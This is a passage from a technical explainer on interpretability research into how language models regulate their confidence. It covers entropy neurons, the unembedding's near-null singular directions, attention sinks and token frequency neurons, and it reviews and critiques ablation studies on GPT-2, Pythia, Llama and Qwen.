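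GPT-2 XL also differed from the smaller models when Baroni and colleagues ablated its top three neurons. They report that confidence increased "rather than decrease", but the same ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium, where it lowered entropy. They probably mean that entropy rose in GPT-2 XL, which would mean that its top three neurons raise confidence on balance, like L22.2882. That would be possible, since weight size and logit variance don't show which way a neuron moves the divisor.

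The final normalization also limits how large the logits can get, because it always rescales GPT-2 XL's stream to a length of 40, the square root of its 1,600 dimensions. The modified model's fixed divisor removes this limit, so an unusually long stream can produce extreme confidence in a wrong token. On three of the 10,000 test sequences, which contained unusual control characters or tabs, the modified model's loss on single tokens reached into the millions. On most other sequences, it was close to the original model.

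The modified models also give a rough bound on how much entropy neurons matter for overall performance. On the kind of web text used for the extra training, the modified GPT-2 Medium had a loss only 0.025 higher than the control. Training for longer didn't close the gap, so the normalization seems to give a small lasting benefit, and regulating confidence may be part of that benefit. But the model evidently performs almost as well without its entropy neurons, at least after some training to adapt.

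### Entropy neurons in newer models

Large output weights are an unreliable sign of an entropy neuron. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched several models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, for neurons that have low logit variance and write mostly to the near-null space. In GPT-2 these neurons had large output weights, as expected, but in Llama-3-8B their weights were smaller than those of other neurons.

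This doesn't contradict the mechanism, because the length of the added vector also depends on the activation. Llama-3-8B has gated neurons, whose activations can get large. The neurons may also add to a near-null part that is already long, which would make shorter vectors effective. We can't tell from the weights alone whether either explanation holds. A search that requires large weights would miss these neurons.

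A similar problem affects a comparison between ordinary language models and the assistants that developers make from them by further training, which often differ in confidence. In each model, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the lowest logit variance. The two lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weight statistics. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

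The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that changes in these neurons' output weights don't explain the difference. A neuron whose output weights stayed the same would still lower confidence more if further training made it fire more strongly. Ruling this out would require comparing the neurons' activations in both models on the same texts, or ablating the neurons in both models and checking whether the difference in confidence remains.

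Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, ablated entropy neurons in three newer models. They selected the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest logit variance and replaced their activations with averages while the models answered questions about a passage. The entropy of the answers fell consistently. Doing the same to a larger set of 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

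Entropy fell when the neurons were held at their averages, so their normal variation must make these models less confident on such questions. Kuleshova and colleagues attribute this to the normalization, but they didn't hold the divisor fixed, so part of the effect could come from direct changes to the logits. In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect comes from such changes.

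## Does the unembedding have a near-null space, and which neurons write to it?

An entropy neuron can work only if the unembedding matrix, W_U, maps some directions in the residual stream almost to zero. The vectors that a matrix maps exactly to zero form its null space. GPT-2 Small's W_U has no obvious reason to have one, because it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257, and only a map to fewer dimensions must send some directions to zero. For a direction to have no effect on any logit, it would have to be at right angles to all 50,257 token rows.

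Models with LayerNorm have one trivial null direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Mean subtraction removes any component along it before the unembedding, so a neuron can't use it to increase the norm that LayerNorm divides by. Any useful near-null space has to come from the other 767 dimensions.

### How strongly the unembedding reads each direction

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens:

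| Token | Row of W_U | Logit change from adding (3, 0) | Logit change from adding (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0.1) | +3 | +0.3 |
| glass | (1, −0.1) | +3 | −0.3 |
| seven | (−1, 0.1) | −3 | +0.3 |
| blue | (−1, −0.1) | −3 | −0.3 |

Both added vectors have length 3. The vector of logit changes has length √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the unembedding scales the first direction by 2 and the second by 0.2. These factors are the matrix's singular values. One could call the second direction near-null compared with the first, though it isn't in the null space.

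In this example the two directions happen to be the coordinate axes. The singular value decomposition finds the corresponding directions for any matrix, by writing it as a sum:

W_U = σ_1 a_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_768 a_768 v_768ᵀ

Each v_i is a direction in the residual stream, and each a_i is a pattern of logit changes over the vocabulary. All of them have length 1, the v_i are at right angles to each other, and so are the a_i. The singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest. Adding one unit of v_i to the normalized stream changes the logits by σ_i a_i, so σ_768 belongs to the direction that moves the logits least. For any added vector c, the squared length of the logit change is:

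σ_1² (c · v_1)² + σ_2² (c · v_2)² + … + σ_768² (c · v_768)²

If the entries of W_U were independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would be about 78% of its largest, so singular values close to zero must come from training.

### The last dozen directions of GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues did this calculation for GPT-2 Small, after the usual folding and centring, and found that the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768. All six of their entropy neurons write almost entirely to the directions beyond the drop. They call the finding striking because it leaves the model about a dozen fewer directions for telling tokens apart.

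The match between the neurons and these directions follows partly from algebra. Centring W_U makes every neuron's average logit effect zero, so the variance of the logit effect is the sum above, with w_out in place of c, divided by the number of tokens. A neuron with a large output weight norm and very low variance therefore has to write mostly to directions with small singular values. This holds only approximately, because the selection measure first divides each token's row by its length. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that any singular values are close to zero, or that a neuron with large weights would put nearly all of its output in the corresponding directions.

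### Scoring neurons by where they write

To search for such neurons in other models, Stolfo and colleagues defined a score ρ. Take the k directions with the smallest singular values. Then:

ρ = √(sum of (w_out · v_i)² over those k directions) / |w_out|

The score is 1 if the neuron writes only to the bottom k directions and 0 if it writes to none of them. The value of k is 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40 for LLaMA2 7B, about 1% of the latter's 4,096 dimensions.

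Because ρ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron with a high ρ can still have a sizeable component outside the bottom directions. When ρ = 0.9, the bottom directions contain 81% of the neuron's squared length, but the component outside them is still √0.19, or 44%, of the neuron's full length. Entropy neurons have to write long vectors, so this component could change particular logits noticeably.

Combining the methods used so far gives this procedure:

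1. Prepare the weights by folding and centring, as for the logit effect.
2. Compute the singular values and directions of W_U, and plot the values in order.
3. Choose k, at a sharp drop if there is one.
4. Calculate ρ and the logit variance for every neuron in the last layer.
5. Pick out the neurons with high ρ and low variance.
6. Mean-ablate each of them twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed, and keep those whose effect mostly disappears when it is fixed.

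The choice of k matters. The table compares the values of k in two studies and gives the ρ that a random vector would typically have, √(k/d) for a stream with d dimensions.

| Model | Study | k | Share of the dimensions | Typical ρ of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Stolfo and colleagues | 12 of 768 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 Small | Tighidet and colleagues | 40 of 768 | 5.2% | 0.23 |
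| LLaMA2 7B | Stolfo and colleagues | 40 of 4,096 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Tighidet and colleagues | 96 of 4,096 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 | Tighidet and colleagues | 48 of 2,048 | 2.3% | 0.15 |

The two studies' estimates of the size of the same model's near-null space differ by a factor of three. Tighidet and colleagues say they defined the space starting from a sharp drop in the singular values, but its share is exactly the same in all four of their other models, which looks more like the result of a fixed rule than of four separate drops.

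Raising k can only raise ρ. A hypothetical GPT-2 Small neuron with 60% of its squared length in the last 12 directions and another 35% in the 28 before them would have a ρ of 0.77 with k = 12 and 0.97 with k = 40, so the larger k would make it look like a nearly perfect entropy neuron. Yet most of those 28 directions come before the drop, where the stream still affects the logits. The logit variance needs no cutoff, because it weights every direction by its squared singular value.

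The cutoff in step 5 is also a judgement. Tighidet and colleagues picked the smallest set of neurons that stood out on both measures, 12 of the 8,192 in the last layer of Phi-1.5 and about 10 of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B. Nobody has shown that a natural boundary separates these neurons from the rest.

The procedure doesn't require large output weights, because the entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B lack them. The length of w_out is also partly arbitrary in a gated neuron. The neuron's activation is proportional to w_in, so multiplying w_out by ten and dividing w_in by ten leaves its output unchanged. Weight decay discourages such uneven scaling, but a neuron with a small w_out can still write long vectors. The length of w_out times the typical size of the activation would better measure how much the neuron writes.

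### Why the normalization matters less in some models

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with high ρ in every model they examined, including GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. The final normalization accounts for most of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but less than half in Pythia and Gemma. ρ can't explain this difference by itself, because it is based on a ranking of directions within one model, and every matrix has a bottom 1% even if the unembedding doesn't shrink those directions to almost nothing.

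Later measurements suggest that Pythia's bottom directions aren't close to null. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computed the unembedding's singular values in ten models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B, and the 1.7B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Xu sorted the directions into twenty bands of equal size and studied the bottom 5%, rather than looking for a drop. The singular values decline smoothly into this band. In every model, the largest value in the band is within 0.3% of the smallest value above it.

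The mean squared singular value in the bottom band was 31% to 41% of the mean over all directions. A vector spread evenly over the band therefore moves the logits 56% to 64% as far (the square roots of those ratios) as a vector of the same length spread evenly over all directions. A neuron couldn't write enough along the band's directions to lengthen the residual stream substantially without also changing the logits a lot.

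Xu found singular values near zero only in the Qwen models, two in the 8B version and three in the 1.7B version. The Pythia models had none, including the 410-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models that Stolfo and colleagues also studied. This would explain why the Pythia models' entropy neurons act mostly by changing particular logits, because these models have no near-null space for the neurons to write to, only directions that affect the logits somewhat less than others.

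The explanation is untested for the other models. Testing it would require plotting each model's smallest singular values against the share of the effect that goes through the normalization. LLaMA2 7B would be informative because its share is as high as GPT-2 Small's. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) plotted the spectrum of LLaMA2 13B and found one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that falls off only at the end. The spectra of the 7B and 70B models looked similar.

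### Where the near-null directions come from

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that the near-null space comes from dropout, a training technique that sets random entries of a vector to zero at each step. This favors storing the same information in several coordinates. Suppose coordinates 5 and 9 of the stream always carry the same signal, so that every token's row in W_U has the same number in both places. Adding 1 to coordinate 5 and subtracting 1 from coordinate 9 then changes no logit, so the redundancy creates a null direction.

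To test this, they compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they use dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for the smallest ten or so. GPT-2 Small's near-null space has about the same number of directions.

This is good evidence that dropout affects the smallest singular values, but it comes from one pair of small models. Stolfo and colleagues expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, though the comparison doesn't test this because it covers only singular values. Dropout is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because large models of LLaMA2's generation were usually trained without it.

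Other training choices also change the spectrum. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million non-embedding parameters, and measured the effective rank of W_U. Effective rank is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to add up to one, so it equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are the same. Larger batches raised the effective rank, and weaker weight decay lowered it substantially.

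But effective rank is a poor measure of a near-null space. If 12 of GPT-2 Small's 768 singular values were zero and the rest were equal, the effective rank would still be 756. The study is useful here as a warning about comparisons between model families. Pythia and GPT-2 differ in batch size and much else, so we can't attribute the difference in their spectra to dropout alone.

The Qwen models got their near-zero directions in another way. The final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and Xu found that this number is close to zero for a few coordinates. The unembedding therefore receives almost nothing from them, whatever its weights are. The stream still varies a lot along these directions. In the 8B model, two of them account for 43% of the stream's variance within the bottom band of 205 directions. In the 1.7B model, three account for 38%.

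These coordinates are well suited to entropy neurons, because RMSNorm includes them in full in its divisor and applies the learned scaling only afterward. Xu didn't look at which neurons write to them, so it isn't known whether Qwen regulates confidence this way.

It is also unclear whether the near-null directions or the neurons that write to them came first. The directions might form early in training, and neurons might then learn to write to them. But a neuron that writes long vectors along a direction also adds noise to the logit of every token whose unembedding row has a component there, so training could shrink those components in response. Measuring the singular values and ρ at successive checkpoints of the same model would show which came first.

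### Attention sinks use the same directions

Other components besides entropy neurons also use directions that the unembedding barely reads. Cancedda studied LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and called the bottom 5% of directions "dark", because the logit lens hardly shows them. The experiments suggested that models use these directions for attention sinks. The initial guess had been that models might keep long-range information about a text there, where it wouldn't interfere with the next prediction.

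An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them has useful information. In that case, many heads attend to the first token, a marker that opens the text, which is called the attention sink. For this to work, the heads must be able to distinguish the sink from other tokens, and what they copy from it should change the prediction as little as possible.

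In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token. The vector persists through most of the model until the last few layers erase it. The MLP in layer 1 writes the corresponding vector in the 7B model, and the MLPs in layers 2 and 8 write it together in the 70B model.

The erasure makes sense given the final normalization. If such a long vector remained at the end, the normalization would divide by a huge number, and the model's prediction for the first word of the text would be nearly uniform.

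Cancedda tested the dark directions by removing parts of the residual stream after a given layer and measuring the loss on 405 English prompts. Removing the dark part after the sink appeared raised the loss sharply. The dark part might matter because of the sink or because of something at the other positions, so Cancedda ran two variations:

- Instead of removing the dark part at each position, swap it with the dark part at the same position in another text. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap leaves the sink intact and scrambles everything else. The sharp rise disappeared.
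- Remove the dark part only at the first token. The sharp rise came back.

The sink therefore accounts for most of the damage. After layer 12 of the 13B model, Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed the quarter of all directions with the next-smallest singular values. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

Sinks and entropy neurons can share these directions without interfering, since early layers write the sink vector at the first token and entropy neurons act in the last layer at every position. They may also use different parts of the band, which has 205 directions in the 7B model, while Stolfo and colleagues counted only 40. Cancedda found a hint of such a division in the 13B model, where some later tokens also attract a lot of attention. From about layer 13 on, the streams of these tokens are unusually dark, but their cosine similarity with the first token's stream is close to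 zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some directions found by a sparse autoencoder also lie in this space and shift the entropy through RMSNorm.

*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence on whether the unread directions or the long vectors come first. It studies massive activations, a handful of coordinates with values far larger than the rest, in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model. Layers keep adding to these coordinates, but the matrices that read the stream respond to them weakly. In the attention layer that reads such a coordinate least, the value matrix's squared response was typically 28% to 43% of the average. During training, this weak response appeared before the feed-forward layers started to amplify the coordinates.

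If entropy neurons developed in the same way, the unembedding would first stop reading some directions, and the neurons would later start writing to them. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked at the matrices inside the layers and single coordinates, not at the singular directions of W_U.

### Small changes in the logits can decide the prediction

Xu's main experiment suggests that writing to the null space can affect the prediction directly, despite the name. Suppose the text in the four-token example is "She poured the milk into the", which comes from Xu. Suppose also that "cup" and "glass" both have a logit of 5, and "seven" and "blue" both have −5. The model then gives "cup" and "glass" almost exactly 50% each.

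Adding (3, 0) to the stream raises the logits of "cup" and "glass" to 8 and lowers the others to −8. Every logit moves by 3, yet the two tokens remain tied at 50%. Adding (0, 3) moves every logit by only 0.3, but "cup" rises to 65% and "glass" falls to 35%. The direction with the smaller singular value matters more here because it is the only one along which the two plausible tokens differ.

A singular value treats all tokens equally, and nearly all of them are implausible in any given context. If δ is the list of logit changes, Xu compares two quantities:

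- logit distance = sum of δ_t² over all tokens, after centring
- prediction change = the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, which for small changes is about half the variance of δ, with each token weighted by its probability

Adding one unit of v_i produces a logit distance of σ_i² and changes the prediction by about ½ σ_i² times the probability-weighted variance of a_i. A small σ_i therefore reduces both by the same factor. The prediction change can still be large relative to the logit distance if the few probable tokens have different entries in a_i.

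Xu ran each of the ten models on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and looked at the prediction after the last token. Xu used a third of the documents to calculate averages. For each of the others, Xu replaced the part of the final stream in the bottom 5% of directions with its average. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of equal size, rescaling each change to the length of the original one. Xu kept the divisor in the final normalization fixed throughout, so the entropy mechanism could not contribute to the measured effect.

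The bottom-band changes had only 0.09 to 0.29 times the logit distance of the random changes, but they changed the prediction several times as much, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen models. They changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, while the random changes did so in 10% to 29%. Replacing the bottom band raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats.

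These averages come mostly from a minority of documents. The median document's loss hardly differed between the bottom-band and random changes, while the tenth of documents with the largest differences accounted for 63% to 115% of the total. A figure above 100% means that the other documents together had a negative difference. The large effects tended to occur where the two leading tokens differed strongly along the bottom band.

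Xu traced this to how the rows of probable tokens are arranged. When one token's row is subtracted from another's, some share of the difference's squared length lies in the bottom band. For two random tokens, that share was less than 5%. For two tokens drawn in proportion to how often the model predicts them, it was 7.2 to 10.8 times higher, and for the two leading candidates in a given context, it rose by a further factor of 1.29 to 1.59. So most of the effect reflects a general difference between common and rare tokens, and context contributes less.

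The result also held at other positions, in computer code and in instruction-tuned models, with one exception among 56 combinations. Letting the divisor change normally made little difference. In those combinations, the prediction change relative to random was 1.00 to 1.21 times its value with the divisor fixed.

Xu points out that Cancedda's heatmaps already showed a sign of this. Removing the dark directions after the final layers of LLaMA2 raised the loss more than removing random ones, even though no attention heads remained to use a sink. Inside the layers, too, a direction with a small singular value can be important. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that removing the smallest tenth of the singular components of some weight matrices can do more damage than removing larger ones.

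Xu's result shows that "null space" is the wrong name for a fixed share of the directions, such as the bottom 5%, but a few directions can still be nearly null. As σ_i approaches zero, so does the prediction change, however the probable tokens are arranged. In the Qwen models, the bottom band contains two or three of these near-zero directions alongside others that do change the prediction. When Xu excluded the near-zero directions and again compared changes of equal length, the band's prediction change rose from 3.5 and 4.1 times that of random changes to 7.7 and 8.5 times. The excluded directions had contributed about 40% of the squared length but very little of the effect.

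GPT-2 Small's last dozen directions are probably like the ones Xu excluded. Xu didn't test GPT-2, but the model's singular values fall close to zero in those directions, and the ablations with a fixed divisor showed that neurons writing to them have little direct effect on the loss. "Near-null" is a fair description of those directions, but it doesn't fit Pythia, where the singular values never get that small.

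Searches for entropy neurons need to take this into account, because both ρ and the logit variance weight all tokens equally. In a model like Pythia, a neuron could score well on both and still change the relative probabilities of "cup" and "glass". Ablating it with the divisor fixed would reveal this, since the loss depends on the probabilities of the plausible tokens. In Pythia and Gemma, the supposed entropy neurons kept most of their effect in that test, possibly in part because they shift probability between the leading candidates.

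## What do confidence-regulating neurons do on real text?

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer). To see what it does on ordinary web text, Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, lowering it to its average wherever it was higher. They then compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

The neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's top guess was right and reduced the spike in loss when the model was confident and wrong, which Stolfo and colleagues call hedging. In one passage, GPT-2 confidently predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes" to form "Mesotherapy". The prediction was wrong, and the loss would have been even higher without the neuron.

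Lowering the model's confidence raises the loss slightly when its favoured token is correct, but can reduce it much more when that token is wrong. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the neuron halves the logits, changing the probabilities to 91% and 9%. If the first token comes next, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10. If the second comes next, it falls from 4.61 to 2.39. Halving the logits therefore lowers the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than 3.7% of the time, but raises it if the model's original 1% was accurate.

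Any neuron that raises entropy would produce the same pattern of small increases and large decreases in loss. To improve the predictions, neuron 11.2378 must also be more active where the model would otherwise be overconfident, and the comparison of losses doesn't show whether it is.

The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, also makes the model less confident. Clipping its activation significantly lowered the entropy of the output, raised the loss on wrong predictions and lowered it on right ones. But this neuron is gated, so its activation can also be strongly negative, and clipping does not change those cases.

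### Repeated text

Models get very confident when a text repeats itself. Much of this confidence comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. After "Mr. Smith ... Mr.", an induction head attends to "Smith" and raises its logit.

Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages from web pages and followed each with a copy of itself. They used 100 passages, or 500 according to an appendix. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of its six entropy neurons changed substantially. In GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, the changes in entropy neurons were among the largest in the last layer.

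Next, they clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average over the first. Clipping 11.2378 had the largest effect, lowering the entropy by up to 70% of its already low value, so this neuron normally makes the model less confident in a repeat than it would otherwise be. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, which suggests that these two neurons make the model more confident.

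In an exact copy, the copied token is always right, so any hedging makes the model's predictions worse once it has recognised the repeat. Such text therefore can't show that hedging is useful. Repeats in real text can break off at any point, so Stolfo and colleagues also picked 1,000 web texts in which a six-token phrase occurs twice. The activations changed in a similar way but by less, and clipping neuron 11.2378's activation to its average on random text lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

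Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raises the entropy. This makes sense because the model has little evidence at that point that the text will continue as before. If the text earlier mentioned "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." might still introduce someone else. After twenty matching tokens, the repeat is much more likely to continue.

These results fit the hedging account, but they don't compare the model's confidence with how often repeats in natural text continue. Suppose the model gave copied tokens 95% probability with the neuron and 99% without it. The neuron would be correcting overconfidence if the copied token came next 95% of the time, but making the model too cautious if it came next 99% of the time.

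### How induction heads activate entropy neurons

When an induction head has nothing to copy, it mostly attends to the first token of the text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore switched off GPT-2 Small's three strongest induction heads (two in layer 5 and one in layer 6) by forcing them to attend to the first token throughout the second copy.

Switching off the strongest head alone lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. As a control, the researchers switched off other heads in layers 5 and 6 that also attend mostly to the first token but don't copy, and this had little effect.

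An induction head's output could affect the neuron by carrying the identity of the copied token or a general signal that a repeat is under way. To separate these effects, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output at each position with its average over the second copy, which contains almost no information about any particular token. The activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8, compared with about 4 when the head was off. About four fifths of the head's influence on the neuron therefore seems to come from the general signal.

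This signal isn't enough by itself, because adding the same average output in the first copy barely raised the neuron's activation. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that a later component might combine the signal with evidence that the current token has appeared before, and activate the neuron only when both are present. They found some support for an intermediate step by measuring how much each earlier component's output lines up with the neuron's input weights. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads contributed little directly, and sometimes moved the activation in the wrong direction. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer contributed more.

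The exception is neuron 11.2870, which the induction heads activate directly. The strongest head raises this neuron's activation on the first few tokens of a repeat and lowers it afterwards. Earlier work found that the same head specialises in long repeats, which could explain why the neuron's activation differs between the start of a repeat and the rest.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context doesn't help a model predict the next token, it does better to predict from how often each token occurs in text overall than to treat all tokens as equally likely, because "the" is still a much better guess than a rare word fragment. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from these overall frequencies, and called them token frequency neurons. These and entropy neurons are the known confidence-regulating neurons.

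The search used Pythia 410M, because the text it was trained on is public and the researchers could count its tokens. If p_t is the share of token t in that text, the frequency direction v has one entry per token:

v_t = ln p_t − (average of ln p over the vocabulary)

Adding a multiple of v to the logits promotes common tokens and suppresses rare ones. This is a direct change to the logits, so unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron doesn't need the final normalization. To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through v, the researchers did the following:

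1. Run the model normally and record the logits z and the loss.
2. Mean-ablate the neuron, and record the new logits z⁻ and the loss.
3. Restore the original amount of v by calculating z⁻ + ((z · v − z⁻ · v) / |v|²) v, and record the loss again.

The change in loss from step 1 to step 2 is the neuron's total effect, and the change from step 1 to step 3 is the part that doesn't go through v. If the neuron only adds or subtracts v, step 3 restores the original logits exactly, so the loss doesn't change between steps 1 and 3. The test of entropy neurons that held the divisor fixed used the same kind of comparison.

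In Pythia 410M, restoring v removed a substantial part of the effect of five last-layer neurons. Ablating such neurons also changed the distance between the model's output and the token frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, with about 60% of the effect going through v. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons changed the distance to the token frequencies much more than the token frequency neurons did. The frequencies for GPT-2 Small were less exact because OpenAI never released its training text, so the researchers used 500 million tokens of similar web text.

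Stolfo and colleagues also found that Pythia's output tends to be closer to the token frequencies when its entropy is higher. They take this as a sign that an uncertain model falls back on those frequencies. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shrinks when the output gets flatter, whatever the cause. Suppose three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a text, and the model gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. The divergence of the output from the frequencies is 3.25. If the model ignored the frequencies and gave each token a third, the divergence would be 0.20. The test that restores v is better evidence because it isolates the frequency direction.

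### Suppressing common tokens to get closer to their frequencies

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, written 23.417, has output weights that point against the frequency direction. When it fires, it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found that, on correctly predicted tokens, the neuron raised the entropy and moved the output towards the token frequencies, although one might expect its effect on common and rare tokens to move the output away from them.

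The table shows how this can happen, using an invented example with a three-token vocabulary and a neuron that subtracts v from the logits once. In the ordinary context, the model already gives the common token a higher probability than its overall frequency, so suppressing that token brings the output closer to the token frequencies. In the second context, the model is copying a rare word.

| Token | Share of all text | Ordinary context, without the neuron | With the neuron | Copying "zebra", without the neuron | With the neuron |
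|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60% | 78% | 60% | 7% | 1% |
| dog | 30% | 20% | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| zebra | 10% | 2% | 10% | 90% | 98% |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, but there is another possible explanation. In most contexts, nearly all rare tokens are implausible, so a good model gives them far less total probability than their combined frequency in the text. Each rare token's average probability over the whole text can still match its frequency, because the model gives it a high probability in the few places where it fits. A model could therefore favor common tokens in most individual predictions without predicting them too often overall.

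In the repeated passages, 23.417 had the opposite effect on confidence. The activations of 23.417 and three other token frequency neurons rose in the second copy. Clipping 23.417 raised the entropy, as did clipping two of the other three, so these three neurons make the model more confident during a repeat. Clipping 23.417 also tended to raise low losses and lower high ones, the reverse of clipping a hedging neuron.

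The "zebra" columns suggest an explanation. When the model is copying a rare word, the word's main competitors are common tokens, so suppressing them gives the copied word even more probability. On a copied "the", the same neuron would lower the model's confidence. Nobody has tested this, but one could by splitting the copied tokens by how common they are. If the explanation is right, the neuron has a fixed effect on common and rare tokens, and its effect on confidence depends on what the model is already predicting.

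### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

If entropy neurons restrain copying, a model without them should be more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this in five models. They recorded how each model completed phrases such as "Paris is the capital of" and treated the answer as its stored knowledge. They then put a false statement in front of the same phrase, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". For the false answers, they chose the three options to which the model gave the lowest probability.

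The model's new answer could match the context ("Italy"), its stored knowledge ("France") or neither. The researchers then mean-ablated the model's entropy neurons and counted how many answers changed category. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other last-layer neurons.

With 12 of its 8,192 last-layer neurons ablated (0.15%), Phi-1.5 named Google instead of Apple as the maker of Mac OS X Panther, and Japanese instead of English as Kentucky's official language, in line with the false statements. (The paper gives the share of neurons as 1.5% in one place and, correctly, as less than 2 per thousand in another.) But few answers changed. In the table, the figures in brackets are the averages for the random sets, and the last column gives the share of random sets that changed fewer answers overall.

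| Model | "Neither" answers that moved to the context's | Stored-knowledge answers that moved to the context's | All answers that changed category | Rank among random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) | 1.0% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) | 0.5% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) | 0.3% | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.1% | 92.5% |
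| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.5% | 91% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. Some answers matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge before ablation. In four of the five models, ablating entropy neurons moved these answers to the context's answer more often than ablating random neurons did. The evidence that entropy neurons protect stored knowledge is much weaker. In Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia, ablating them moved fewer stored-knowledge answers to the context's answer than ablating random neurons did. The difference was small in Phi-1.5, and only Mistral showed a clear effect.

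Ablation also moved some of the "neither" answers to stored knowledge. The share was 3.1% in Llama, compared with 0.1% for random sets, and 1.1% in Phi-1.5, compared with 0.2%. Part of the effect may therefore be that ablation shifts answers towards whichever of the two sources was already close behind the model's top choice.

The "neither" category can also include answers from stored knowledge. When told that the capital of Harney County was in Taiwan, Llama answered "Burns". This counted as "neither" because the model had answered "Oregon" without the false statement. But Burns is the county seat and is in Oregon, so the answer must have come from stored knowledge. Some answers that moved from "neither" to the context could therefore have moved away from stored knowledge that the labels missed.

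The results also depend on the replacement value. With the median activation instead of the mean, the share of Llama's answers that changed fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the entropy neurons' rank fell from 99% to 84%.

### How neurons that preserve rankings can change answers

Entropy neurons are supposed to change a model's confidence while barely changing the ranking of tokens. The models in these experiments always gave their most probable token, so it may seem odd that ablating these neurons changes any answers.

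Llama and Mistral use RMSNorm, so a change in the divisor alone can't change their top token. Apart from any rounding errors, their changed answers must come from the neurons' direct effects on particular logits. If "Apple" has a logit of 5.00 and "Google" 4.95, raising "Google" by 0.06 relative to "Apple" is enough to change the answer. Larger changes to the neurons can have much larger effects. When Tighidet and colleagues set Llama's entropy neurons to three standard deviations above their averages, or to their maximum if that was lower, 99.5% of the answers changed category.

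About 99% or more of the answers stayed in the same category under mean ablation, which largely fits the claim that the neurons rarely change the top token. It's harder to explain why the changes favour the context in most models. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its direct effect can't single out "Google" after one prompt and "Japanese" after another. But the false answers might share a property, such as being unusual completions, and the neurons might suppress tokens with that property in general.

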